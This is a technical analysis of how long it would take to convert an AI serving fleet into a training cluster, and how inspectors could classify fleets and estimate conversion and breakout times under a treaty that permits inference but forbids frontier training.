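# Converting an AI Inference Fleet into a Training Cluster: How Long It Takes and Who Would Notice

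## What separates a serving fleet from a training cluster

AI companies use accelerators (chips designed for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) mainly for training and inference. In training, thousands of accelerators spend weeks or months adjusting one shared set of numbers to create a model. Inference, also called serving, runs the finished model to answer requests. A serving fleet is a group of accelerators used for inference, while a training cluster is a group connected by a network fast enough for thousands of them to train one model together. Many accelerators can do either job, so the owner of a serving fleet could try to convert it into a training cluster, largely by changing the network and software.

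Suppose that two governments allow each other to serve AI models but not to train frontier ones, meaning models at or beyond the level of today's best. The value of that agreement depends on how long it would take either side to convert its serving fleet to training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival states and finds that it holds only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. In its worked example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later, because computing power keeps growing. Voluntary cooperation fails once that time drops below 6.89 months. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that serving and research share one stock of chips, which can move between uses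 without delay. Any time a real fleet needs for rewiring would give the other side longer to respond, which would help if rewiring takes months but make almost no difference if it takes days.

An agreement that permits serving but forbids frontier training is worth preparing for, although no text exists yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has since proposed that pacing should shift computing power from the riskiest research towards inference and new applications, which would leave more accelerators in serving fleets. On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing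 human control?*. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed to hold regular talks. The aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* include shared testing practices and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but not a limit on training. President Trump has also declared his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

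### The hardware, from the chip outward

A server commonly holds eight accelerators, alongside ordinary processors that handle general work. Very fast, short links connect the accelerators inside the server. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects them through a dedicated switch chip called NVSwitch, so that several accelerators can share memory and work almost as one large chip.

A pod is a group of accelerators, from a few to a few hundred, with very fast links among them and enough memory to serve a model on its own. It may be a single server, a rack or several racks. A pod needs several accelerators because large models do not fit on one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, does not fit at its usual 16-bit precision even on a server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators.

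Traffic leaves a server through network cards. Cisco's *Demystifying AI/ML Infrastructure for a Network Engineer* describes a design in which each accelerator has its own card, running at 400 gigabits per second. The card reads and writes the accelerator's memory directly, without copying the data through the operating system. A cable connects the card to a switch, which forwards data towards its destination. Except over short distances, the cable is optical fibre, and each end needs an optical transceiver, a plug-in part that converts between electrical signals and light.

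The switch in Cisco's example has 64 ports, so it can join at most 64 accelerators. To connect more, engineers arrange switches in layers, with "leaf" switches connecting to the servers and "spine" switches connecting the leaves. Cisco's unit of 256 accelerators uses eight leaves and four spines. The first card of every server connects to the first leaf, the second card to the second leaf, and so on. Each leaf has 32 ports facing servers and 32 facing spines, so it can send as much data upward as it receives from below. This layout is called a fat-tree, and it lets all endpoints communicate at full speed at once. It requires a lot of hardware, since even 256 accelerators need 12 switches and 512 links, half of them between switches.

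A data centre for AI usually contains several separate networks, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart:

- The back-end network joins pods to one another and carries training traffic. The cards, leaves and spines just described belong to it.
- The front-end network brings in requests and data and carries out answers. It is slower.
- The storage network supplies training data and saved copies of models.
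- A small management network lets operators control the machines.

A serving fleet needs the front-end network. Whether a back-end network is also useful depends on what the accelerators have to exchange, which varies with the workload.

### What one training step does

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times.

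To use many accelerators at once, the usual method is to load a copy of the model into every pod and give each copy different text. In the forward pass, each copy processes its tokens and makes predictions. In the backward pass, it works back from the errors and computes a gradient for every parameter: a number that shows which way, and how strongly, a small change in that parameter would affect the error. The pods then exchange gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, after which every pod holds the average over all of them. Each copy changes its parameters by the same amount, and the next step begins. With N copies, in simplified form:

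new parameters = old parameters − (step size) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / N

where each g is one copy's full set of gradients.

The average includes gradients from every copy, so no pod can finish the step until the gradients of all the others have arrived in some form. Each parameter has one gradient, so the message is about as large as the model. If the pods skipped the exchange, their copies would drift apart, and 256 pods would produce 256 different models, each trained on a small part of the text. Engineers call training with this exchange data-parallel, and they call it synchronous when every copy waits for the average at every step.

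Serving runs only the forward pass. The parameters stay fixed, so there is nothing to average across copies of the model. A pod receives tokens from a user and returns tokens, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that neither step depends on what any other copy is doing. The accelerators inside a pod still exchange data constantly because each holds only part of the model, and some serving designs spread one copy over enough servers to need fast links between them. But separate copies can run in different buildings with no connection between them, without users seeing any difference.

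### Gradients against tokens

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used published figures to estimate the difference in bytes for Llama 3.1 405B. They chose this model because Meta had published details of both its training and its serving. It is now old and serves as an illustration.

Their pod has 128 H100s, the group size that Meta used for each copy during most of the model's training. The model has 405 billion parameters and therefore 405 billion gradients. At 16 bits, or two bytes, apiece, they come to about 812 GB by Scher and Thiergart's count (plain multiplication gives 810). Each pod must send that amount and receive that amount at every step, and a step takes 6.2 seconds:

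812 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second in each direction

For serving, they start from Meta's measurement that 16 accelerators can read in about 5,000 tokens a second. Scaled up to 128 accelerators, that makes 40,000 tokens a second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85 KB per second

The first result is about 1.5 million times the second. The serving figure is on the high side because it is based on a pod that only reads. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens a second on the same 16 accelerators, or 17 KB per second for the pod. A pod in training takes in only about 45 KB of text tokens per second, so practically all of the traffic between pods consists of gradients.

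If each of the pod's 128 accelerators has its own 400-gigabit card, the pod can in principle send 6,400 GB a second, enough to transfer one step's gradients in about an eighth of a second. Over a link just fast enough for the tokens, the same transfer would take about 110 days, and training takes many thousands of steps. Scher and Thiergart note that if the exchange took 60 seconds, training would take roughly ten times as long, because the accelerators would stand idle for most of each step. Training clusters have links far faster than their average traffic requires because the data comes in bursts and the accelerators lose time waiting for it. The average here, 131 GB per second, is only about 2 per cent of the 128 cards' combined capacity.

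The estimate covers only synchronous data-parallel training. Another common method, pipeline parallelism, puts different layers of one model in different pods, which exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for each parameter. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this produces at least about 1,000 times the traffic of serving, which is still a wide gap but far smaller than 1.5 million times. Low-communication training methods also narrow the gap, and reinforcement learning may not fit the comparison well because it consists largely of inference.

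Faster serving has also reduced the ratio since 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients total 1.34 TB per step, so training needs about 134 GB per second each way, assuming ten seconds a step. This is almost the same as for Llama. But a current accelerator can process up to about 10,000 tokens a second, compared with the roughly 300 implied by the Llama estimate. At two bytes a token, a pod of 72 accelerators then needs about 1.4 MB per second for serving, and the ratio falls to around 100,000.

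They also measured the difference on a very small system of two servers, each with two older Nvidia A100 accelerators. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB per second during training and about 10 KB per second during serving, again a factor of 100,000. The match with the DeepSeek estimate is partly luck, since the models were small and the stream of requests was light, but the experiment does confirm the direction and rough scale of the difference. It also tested image generation, which peaked at about 700 KB per second with one request every two seconds. A busy pod that serves images will therefore carry much more than 85 KB per second, and the gap for such a fleet will be smaller.

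Serving resembles training traffic in one way: an operator must load the model into a pod before it can answer requests, which for Llama means moving the same 812 GB. This transfer happens once per model and in one direction, so a slower network can handle it by taking longer, whereas training repeats the exchange every few seconds for weeks.

The reference fleet for the calculations in later sections has 32,768 accelerators, grouped into 256 pods of 128. For serving, the pods can run as 256 separate machines, each with a modest connection to the outside. To train one model by the standard method, all 256 must exchange over a hundred gigabytes per second, in step. A serving fleet already has the accelerators, the fast links inside each pod, the power supply and the cooling, but it usually lacks the network between pods that training requires. Some fleets have a full back-end network because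 their owners originally built them for training, while others use chips that are poorly suited to training whatever the network.

### Conversion time, detection time and breakout time

Three lengths of time decide whether a conversion could succeed before anyone responds.

Conversion time runs from the decision to convert until the cluster can run a large training job steadily. It includes testing and repair, since a cluster that trains for an hour and then stops because of a faulty link is not finished.

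Breakout time is conversion time plus the length of the shortest training run that would matter. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In both settings the new equipment is harmless until it has produced something. How long the run must be depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent and on how many accelerators the converter has, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. A run that lasts too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the limit at about 4.5 months under present conditions, in which computation per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods threefold and spending on frontier training 3.5-fold. The figure is the inverse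 of the combined growth rate:

1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years

An agreement that slowed those trends would make longer runs worthwhile. Breakout time depends on the shortest run that would matter, and 4.5 months is an upper limit, so an assessor who used 4.5 months as the expected length could overestimate how much warning there would be.

Detection time runs from the first step of a conversion until the verifier, the party that checks compliance, is confident that a conversion is under way. It starts later than conversion time, which can include weeks of planning on paper. That planning gives an inspector nothing to find, so it should not count as warning. The time left to respond is the breakout time minus any planning before the first step and minus the detection time. Gan makes a similar deduction, subtracting the delay before a response takes effect from the follower's catch-up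 time. If a verifier needs two weeks to confirm a conversion and the government it works for needs three months to act, the verifier has to plan for three and a half months.

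## Finding out what kind of fleet it is

How long a conversion takes depends mostly on what the owner already has. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a catalogue of research questions, ask how long an actor would need for key AI activities "given different starting capabilities". A serving fleet can start in one of four states: it shares a network that already carries training, it has such a network but throttled, it has no back-end network, or its chips are unsuitable for training however they are connected. Two fleets with the same number of accelerators and the same electricity bill can therefore differ by weeks in conversion time.

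### Shared network

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 and R1 models, has described moving servers between the two uses every day. According to its early 2025 account, reproduced in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), all the servers answer users during the day, when demand is high, and DeepSeek moves some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, the two models occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

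That makes 2,224 accelerators at the peak and 1,814 on average. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on 2,048 H800s, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, so its serving fleet at the midday peak was slightly larger than the cluster that trained those models. The overview gives no switching time, but the servers have to be back before demand rises in the morning, so the change can hardly take more than a few hours. DeepSeek also uses the same file system for saved copies of models in training and cached data in serving, according to its *open infra index*.

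An analyst can infer only so much from this, because the reference fleet is about 15 times as large as DeepSeek's was at its peak, and "research and training" at night may mean many small jobs. DeepSeek's accelerators may also be in more than one place. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* describes them as geographically distributed to an extent, and as shared among trading, inference, training and research.

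Other operators have worked in a similar way for years. *EasyScale* (2022) describes a production cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs that once handled only serving and development work. The operators then let training jobs use the GPUs that serving left idle. On one measured day, those jobs held 459 GPUs on average. They filled newly idle GPUs within five minutes and gave them up within seconds when serving needed them back. Serving took GPUs back 362 times that day, and no training job failed. But these were separate jobs that together used a few hundred GPUs, so the five-minute figure does not apply to one job on tens of thousands.

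Much of the engineering in such systems goes into returning accelerators to serving quickly. *ModelLess* (2026) points out that a training job can tolerate minutes of interruption, while a serving instance has to be back within seconds. *DynaTrain* (2026) notes that ordinary training software must save its state and restart to use extra accelerators, which wastes time if capacity comes and goes all day. An owner who converts a fleet permanently avoids both problems, because the accelerators don't have to return to serving and one restart is enough.

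To identify a shared network, an assessor can check whether training jobs have ever run on these servers and how many accelerators the largest training job used. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records both. The size of the largest job is more useful because it shows how much of the network has already worked as a unit. If there are no such records, the network plan shows whether every accelerator has its own network card and whether the upper-level switches connect the whole hall.

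### Why newer serving systems need fast links

Two changes in how large models are served have given many operators a reason to install a back-end network in their serving fleets. A serving fleet would have no use for one if its pods exchanged only tokens with the outside world, as in the Llama estimate.

The first is the mixture-of-experts model. Much of such a model consists of many smaller parts, called experts, and a routing module picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 per cent, for any one token. Each expert therefore processes only a small share of the tokens. To keep the chips busy, the operator spreads the experts over many accelerators and sends them the combined requests of many users. But at layer after layer, the system has to send each token's intermediate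 result to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts and collect the answers. Each intermediate result is a list of thousands of numbers, far more data than the token itself.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes reproducing DeepSeek's system on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second and generated 22,300 output tokens a second. The links inside one server cannot join 96 accelerators, so a system like this needs network cards and fast switches to connect the servers.

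The second change is that the same system also separates prompt processing from text generation. One group of accelerators processes the prompt, and another generates the answer token by token. The two stages strain the hardware differently, and separating them keeps a long prompt from holding up other users' answers. But the second group cannot start without the intermediate results that the first group computes for each prompt, called the KV cache. The system has to move this cache, which is far larger than the text, from the first group to the second.

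A server looking up stored caches in DeepSeek's file system can read more than 40 GiB (about 43 GB) per second at peak. In the Llama example, a pod of 16 servers sent 131 GB of gradients per second, or about 8 GB per server. The first figure is a peak and the second is an average, and the cache may travel over a storage network. Even so, a server that only answers users can need a connection fast enough for training.

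Newer hardware, however, gives an operator less need of a back-end network for serving than eight-chip servers do. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in a single rack at up to 1,800 GB per second per GPU, counting both directions, compared with 100 GB per second for a 400-gigabit network card. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take up only about 9 GB on each of the 72 GPUs, so all the traffic between experts can stay inside the rack.

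So a fast network between servers is weak evidence of an owner's intentions, but the number of servers it joins is stronger evidence. Serving alone can explain a network that joins a dozen servers, but not a full fat-tree across all 4,096 servers of a fleet like the reference one. The owner of such a fleet may, however, want the flexibility that DeepSeek uses every night.

### Colossus 1, from training to serving

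Fleets can also move from training to inference. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built for its Grok models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the deal provides more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, and that Claude's paying subscribers will benefit. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) records that Musk wrote he was comfortable with the lease because training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2.

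Press reports soon gave a less flattering reason. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that puts the fleet at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In synchronous training, the faster chips in such a mixture have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI got only 11 per cent of the cluster's theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google got 40 per cent or more from theirs. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* attributes the 11 per cent figure to The Information, a technology news site.

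Bloomberg's anonymous sources described a somewhat different problem. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, SpaceX wanted to train on three campuses at once and ran into delays when it linked Colossus 1 to two sites more than 10 miles away. An ageing network and the mixture of chips made the delays worse. *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* adds that SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg.

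Neither account shows that Colossus 1 cannot train, and an analyst who struck it off the list because of its mixed chips would be making a serious mistake. xAI had trained there before it moved the work to Colossus 2. The distance alone is a weak explanation, because light crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond and a training step lasts seconds. The capacity of the links probably mattered more. An owner could deal with the mixture of chips by leaving some out and running a job on the 150,000 H100s alone, which is more than four times the reference fleet. Even if the 11 per cent is right, 220,000 accelerators at that rate do as much work as 60,000 at 40 per cent.

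Anthropic's announcement mentions no change to the network, so the safest assumption is that Colossus 1 is still in the shared-network state. The site may not be used only for serving, since IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) says the capacity is for training and inference. The lease is not a lasting barrier to training either. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Under the terms that Anthropic filed in October 2026, either side can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. The notice period determines when the owner could have the accelerators back, but doesn't affect how soon the tenant could train on them.

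One site can also be used for both training and inference. According to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Grok 5 is being trained at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity. An assessor should classify each separately networked group of accelerators, because a label for the whole site could hide the part that matters.

### Throttled network

A throttled fleet has a back-end network, but something keeps it from carrying training traffic. The cause may be a speed setting in the switches, a bandwidth limiter at the edge of each pod, or unplugged cables.

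An agreement could create this state on purpose. The main example is a proposal by Scher and Thiergart for groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and very little bandwidth to the outside, enough for tokens but too little for gradients. They expect this to need only minor modifications to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but they would not have to see any code. A fleet like Colossus 1 could have a shared network when the agreement begins and a throttled one by the end of the first inspection.

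Newer serving systems make the limit harder to choose. The 96-accelerator system that LMSYS describes would fit inside a group of 128, so the limit would not affect it, but a cache shared by many groups would have to send data between them. If each of a group's 16 servers could read 43 GB per second from outside, the group's total would be nearly 690 GB per second, about five times what Llama's gradients require. A limit that high would not slow training. Operators will have commercial reasons to ask for such exceptions, and each one would make the fleet's network more like a shared one again.

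The assessor needs to know what it would take to undo the throttling. If it is a setting, the assessor should find out who can change it and whether anyone else would learn of the change. If staff have unplugged cables, the assessor should check whether the cables are still beside the ports. If staff have removed the transceivers but stored them nearby, reinstalling them would take days. If the owner has sold the transceivers or shipped them abroad, the fleet is closer to having no back-end network, and the assessor should reclassify it.

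### No back-end network

Some fleets never had the network cards, switches and fibre that training uses. *ROSE* (2026) reports that many AI organisations run their serving clusters separately from their training clusters, sometimes in different data centres. The links between the two carry only 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Cloud companies also sell machines both with and without a training network. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, the ND H100 v5 machines have a dedicated training-grade connection for every accelerator, while the NC H100 v5 machines have only ordinary Ethernet.

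The speed of a link means little until one knows how many accelerators share it. Suppose that a pod of 128 has to send Llama's 812 GB of gradients at every 6.2-second step:

| Connection out of the pod | Total speed | Time to send 812 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One 10-gigabit link for the pod | 1.25 GB/s | about 11 minutes |
| One 200-gigabit link for the pod | 25 GB/s | about 32 seconds |
| A 10-gigabit link for each of 16 servers | 20 GB/s | about 41 seconds |
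| A 200-gigabit link for each of 16 servers | 400 GB/s | about 2 seconds |

The first three would slow standard training badly. The last would lengthen each step by only about a third, even if the accelerators sat idle while waiting, provided that the switches further up could carry traffic from all the pods at once. A fleet recorded as having no back-end network can therefore still be able to train if its front-end network is fast. The inspector should ask for the speed of each server's connection, then follow the cables upward to see where capacity drops.

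It also helps to ask how far the owner has prepared. Servers may have empty slots for a second set of cards, and the hall may have fibre trays and free rack space for switches. Builders often leave room to grow, so none of this is suspicious in itself, but it makes conversion faster.

Two uses of such fleets fall outside this classification. The first is in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating rollouts is ordinary inference, and *ROSE* proposes borrowing serving accelerators for it when demand is high, while the learning stays on the training cluster. An owner with a permitted or hidden training cluster elsewhere could thus use a serving fleet for part of the work without converting it. The second is training across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips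 each might carry out a large run together, so even a fleet with small halls could pose a risk.

### Unsuitable chips

The last state depends on the accelerators themselves. Four properties decide whether a chip can train a large model.

Memory is the easiest to check. Serving needs room for the parameters and the users' caches. Training also has to hold the gradients and, with the usual method, a more precise copy of every parameter and two running averages that steady the updates. At 16 bits for the parameters and gradients and 32 bits for the rest, the total per parameter is:

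2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes

Training a model of 405 billion parameters takes about 6.5 TB of memory, eight times the 0.8 TB needed to serve it. A pod of 128 H100s, with 80 GB each, has 10.2 TB. The same number of Nvidia T4s, an older serving chip with 16 GB, has only 2 TB, so it could hold the model for serving but not for training. Both memory requirements leave out the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up further space.

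Training also requires suitable number formats. Models can be served with coarse numbers, and Nvidia's newest chips support a format with only four bits. Gradients vary enormously in size, so if a chip could handle nothing finer, many of the smallest would round to zero. But support for a four-bit format doesn't show that a chip can't train models, since the same Nvidia chips also handle finer formats. DeepSeek serves its models in the same 8-bit and 16-bit formats it used to train them, so any chip that can run its models in those formats also has the main formats for training.

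The other two properties are the links between chips and the software. Chips that can exchange data only through the server's general-purpose connections will spend much of each training step waiting. If the existing software can run only the forward pass, the chips need new software before they can be used for training, and writing it for an unfamiliar design may take a skilled team many months.

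Few widely used chips fail all of these tests. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has much less computing power than an H100 but ample memory and fast links, so it suits serving and can still train models slowly. SemiAnalysis estimated its production at over one million in nine months. Google introduced its Ironwood chip in 2025 for inference, but it can also train models. Amazon's Trainium is named for training, but Anthropic lists it among the chips it uses to both train and run Claude. Chips such as Groq's are much less suited to training because each holds its part of the model in only a few hundred megabytes of very fast memory. A single training copy of the 405-billion-parameter model would need about 13,000 chips with 500 MB each.

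Whether a fleet is "unsuitable" also depends on what the agreement forbids. *Aryl* (2022) describes a company that trained mainly on V100s, Nvidia's training chip of the time, and kept a separate cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, mainly T4s, for serving. It lent idle serving GPUs to training jobs, and up to 21 per cent of the jobs in its records could run on any type of GPU. The T4s could train small models but would be of little use for a frontier model. Running one job across both kinds of chip was still experimental.

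### The four states and their conversion times

No operator appears to have published a measured time for converting a whole fleet, so the times below are estimates. They assume the reference fleet, an owner with experienced staff and tested training software, and all the parts on site. They cover the physical and software changes but not the long testing that a large cluster needs before it runs steadily. DeepSeek's nightly changeover supports the estimate for a shared network, though at a smaller scale. For a fleet with no back-end network, a rough ceiling is the 122 days that The Next Web reports the first Colossus took to build. That time included the building work and the installation of the accelerators, which are already done in a serving fleet.

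If the evidence fits two states, the assessor should plan for the faster one until an inspection rules it out.

| Starting state | What is missing | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Training jobs in place of serving software | Hours |
| Throttled network | Full link speed, and perhaps cables or transceivers to refit | Hours for a setting, days for cables |
| No back-end network | Network cards, switches, fibre and transceivers | Weeks |
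| Unsuitable chips | Accelerators that can train a frontier model | Not feasible without new chips |

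## Listing the missing parts and getting hold of them

A fleet with no back-end network needs one before its pods can train a model together by the standard method. The size of that network depends on N, the number of accelerators it has to connect, and k, the number of ports on each switch. An assessor can use N and k to work out how many switches, cables and transceivers the owner must get, and then estimate how long getting them would take.

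### The fat-tree formulas

In a fat-tree, a leaf switch with k ports uses half of them for accelerators and half for the layer above, so N accelerators need 2N/k leaves. In a two-layer network, the N links running up from the leaves fill all the ports of N/k spine switches. Including the N links between accelerators and leaves, the total is 3N/k switches and 2N links. For Cisco's unit of 256 accelerators with 64-port switches, the formulas give 12 switches and 512 links, which matches the design.

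Two layers can only grow so far. Every spine needs a port for every leaf, so there can be at most k leaves, and the network can serve at most k × k/2, or k²/2, endpoints. Beyond that it needs a third layer. The middle layer splits its ports in the same way as the leaves and has just as many switches, while the top layer faces only downward and needs half as many:

switches = 2N/k + 2N/k + N/k = 5N/k

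links = N + N + N = 3N

maximum number of endpoints = k³/4

*Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) gives the same result as a port count, with each endpoint taking up three switch ports in a two-layer network and five in a three-layer one. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) also gives the k³/4 limit.

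With 64-port switches, two layers can serve up to 2,048 accelerators and three layers up to 65,536. The reference fleet has 32,768, so it needs three layers, with 1,024 leaf switches, 1,024 in the middle and 512 at the top. That makes 2,560 switches and 98,304 links. If every link is optical and has a transceiver at each end, the owner also needs 196,608 transceivers. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same numbers of switches and transceivers for a cluster of this size.

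The transceiver count is a maximum because copper cables don't need transceivers. An optical module also draws roughly 100 times as much power as a one-metre copper cable, according to Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*. But as speeds rise, passive copper becomes impractical beyond a metre or two, as Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* explains. In the layout described earlier, each server's eight cards connect to eight different leaves, most of which will be too far away for copper.

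### The rest of the list

Each accelerator needs a network card, so the conversion requires 32,768 cards if the servers have none. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that each of DeepSeek's training servers has eight 400-gigabit cards for training traffic and a ninth for storage.

The network also needs electricity. Wang and colleagues assume 18 watts for each switch port and 9 watts for each transceiver:

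(2,560 × 64 × 18 W) + (196,608 × 9 W) ≈ 4.7 MW

Colossus 1 has about 300 megawatts for 220,000 GPUs, or 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate the reference fleet draws about 45 megawatts, and the new network would add a tenth to that. Nearly all of the added power turns into heat, so the hall would need the same amount of extra cooling. An owner with no spare power or cooling could switch off about 3,500 accelerators instead, so a hall at its power limit could still be converted.

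If we assume that 20 switches fit in a rack, the switches will fill 128 racks. Each rack would draw about 35 kilowatts, as much as three eight-accelerator servers. The length of fibre depends on the building, but at an assumed average of 30 metres per link, the total is nearly 3,000 kilometres.

Storage is harder to estimate. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an earlier DeepSeek cluster with 10,000 A100s and nearly 200 storage servers. At the same ratio, the reference fleet would have about 650. A single training run on text would probably need far fewer, since even 15 trillion tokens take up only 60 TB at four bytes each. A saved copy of a 405-billion-parameter model partway through training takes up about 5.7 TB, at 14 bytes per parameter without the gradients. The storage has to save these copies quickly, but if the fleet already stores caches for its users, its storage may be fast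 enough.

| Part | Amount for the reference fleet |
|---|---|
| Network cards | 32,768 |
| 64-port switches | 2,560 |
| Links | 98,304 |
| Optical transceivers | Up to 196,608 |
| Rack space | About 128 racks |
| Power and cooling | About 4.7 MW |
| Storage servers | Up to about 650 |

Wang and colleagues price a switch port at $694 and a transceiver at $199, which puts the switches and transceivers at $153 million. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates $7,500 per endpoint for a three-layer fat-tree, or about $245 million. Transceivers may well cost more now than in 2023. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) predicted shipments of nearly 63 million fast modules (800 gigabits per second or more) in 2026. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* predicted a market value that works out to about $410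 per module, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same products. At that price Wang's total rises to about $195 million. A reasonable range is therefore $150 million to $250 million, plus about $50 million for network cards at an assumed $1,500 each. Storage, fibre and labour are extra.

The missing network parts cost much less than the owner has already spent on the fleet, so money is unlikely to delay a state or a large company. Data centres commonly budget 10 per cent of their cost for networking, according to *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024). *RailX* (2025) calculates that the back-end network for racks of 72 GPUs adds 21.9 per cent to the cost.

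### How much network is enough

The list above is for a full-speed network built from 64-port switches, and an owner could do with much less.

Switches with more ports reduce the number of parts needed without any loss of speed. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) assumes a 102.4-terabit-per-second switch, which an operator can set up as 256 ports of 400 gigabits per second. With k = 256, two layers of switches serve exactly 32,768 endpoints. The reference fleet then needs 384 switches, 85 per cent fewer than before, and at most 131,072 transceivers.

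The owner could also leave out connections that training hardly uses. Wang and colleagues analysed the traffic of several large training jobs and found that over 99 per cent of GPU pairs exchanged no data. Nearly all the traffic between groups ran between GPUs in the same position, such as from the first GPU of one group to the first of another, so they propose a separate network for each position. Data for a GPU in a different position first crosses the fast links inside the sender's group. With 64-port switches, this cuts the parts list for 32,768 GPUs to 1,536 switches and 131,072 transceivers, and the cost by 38 per cent. By their calculation, ordinary models train just as fast, while in mixture-of-experts models the traffic among experts takes 8.2 to 11.2 per cent longer.

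This saving depends on large groups of accelerators that share fast links. If a group has only eight, each position has 4,096 members, too many for two layers of 64-port switches, and the list of missing parts is as long as before.

DeepSeek has tested a similar idea on real hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with eight separate two-layer networks, one for each card in a server, and compared this with a conventional single network. The GPUs processed 272.80 billion tokens a day on the separate networks and 272.52 billion on the single one, a difference within measurement error. The separate networks cost an estimated $4,390 per endpoint, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. With 64-port switches, the design can connect at most 16,384 GPUs. With 128-port switches, which are common for Ethernet, it could connect the whole reference fleet using 768 switches.

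A third way to save is to oversubscribe the network, so that its upper layers can carry only part of what the accelerators can send at once. If each 64-port leaf in the reference fleet has 48 ports facing accelerators and only 16 facing upward, the list shrinks to about 1,200 switches and 109,000 transceivers. In the worst case each pod can send at a third of full speed. Sending Llama's 812 GB of gradients then takes about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.13, which makes little difference to a 6.2-second step.

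An owner could go further and install one 400-gigabit card for every eight accelerators. The network would then have 4,096 endpoints and need only 320 switches and 24,576 transceivers. A pod of 128 accelerators would take about one second to send its gradients, which would lengthen each training step by about a sixth if the accelerators sat idle during the transfer. This estimate assumes the pod sends the minimum amount of data. Common methods of averaging gradients send more, so each step could lengthen by closer to a third.

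| Network for the reference fleet | Switches | Transceivers, at most | Time to send 812 GB from a pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 64-port switches | 2,560 | 196,608 | 0.13 s |
| Full speed, 256-port switches | 384 | 131,072 | 0.13 s |
| Oversubscribed 3 to 1, 64-port switches | About 1,200 | About 109,000 | 0.4 s |
| One card per eight accelerators, 64-port switches | 320 | 24,576 | 1 s |

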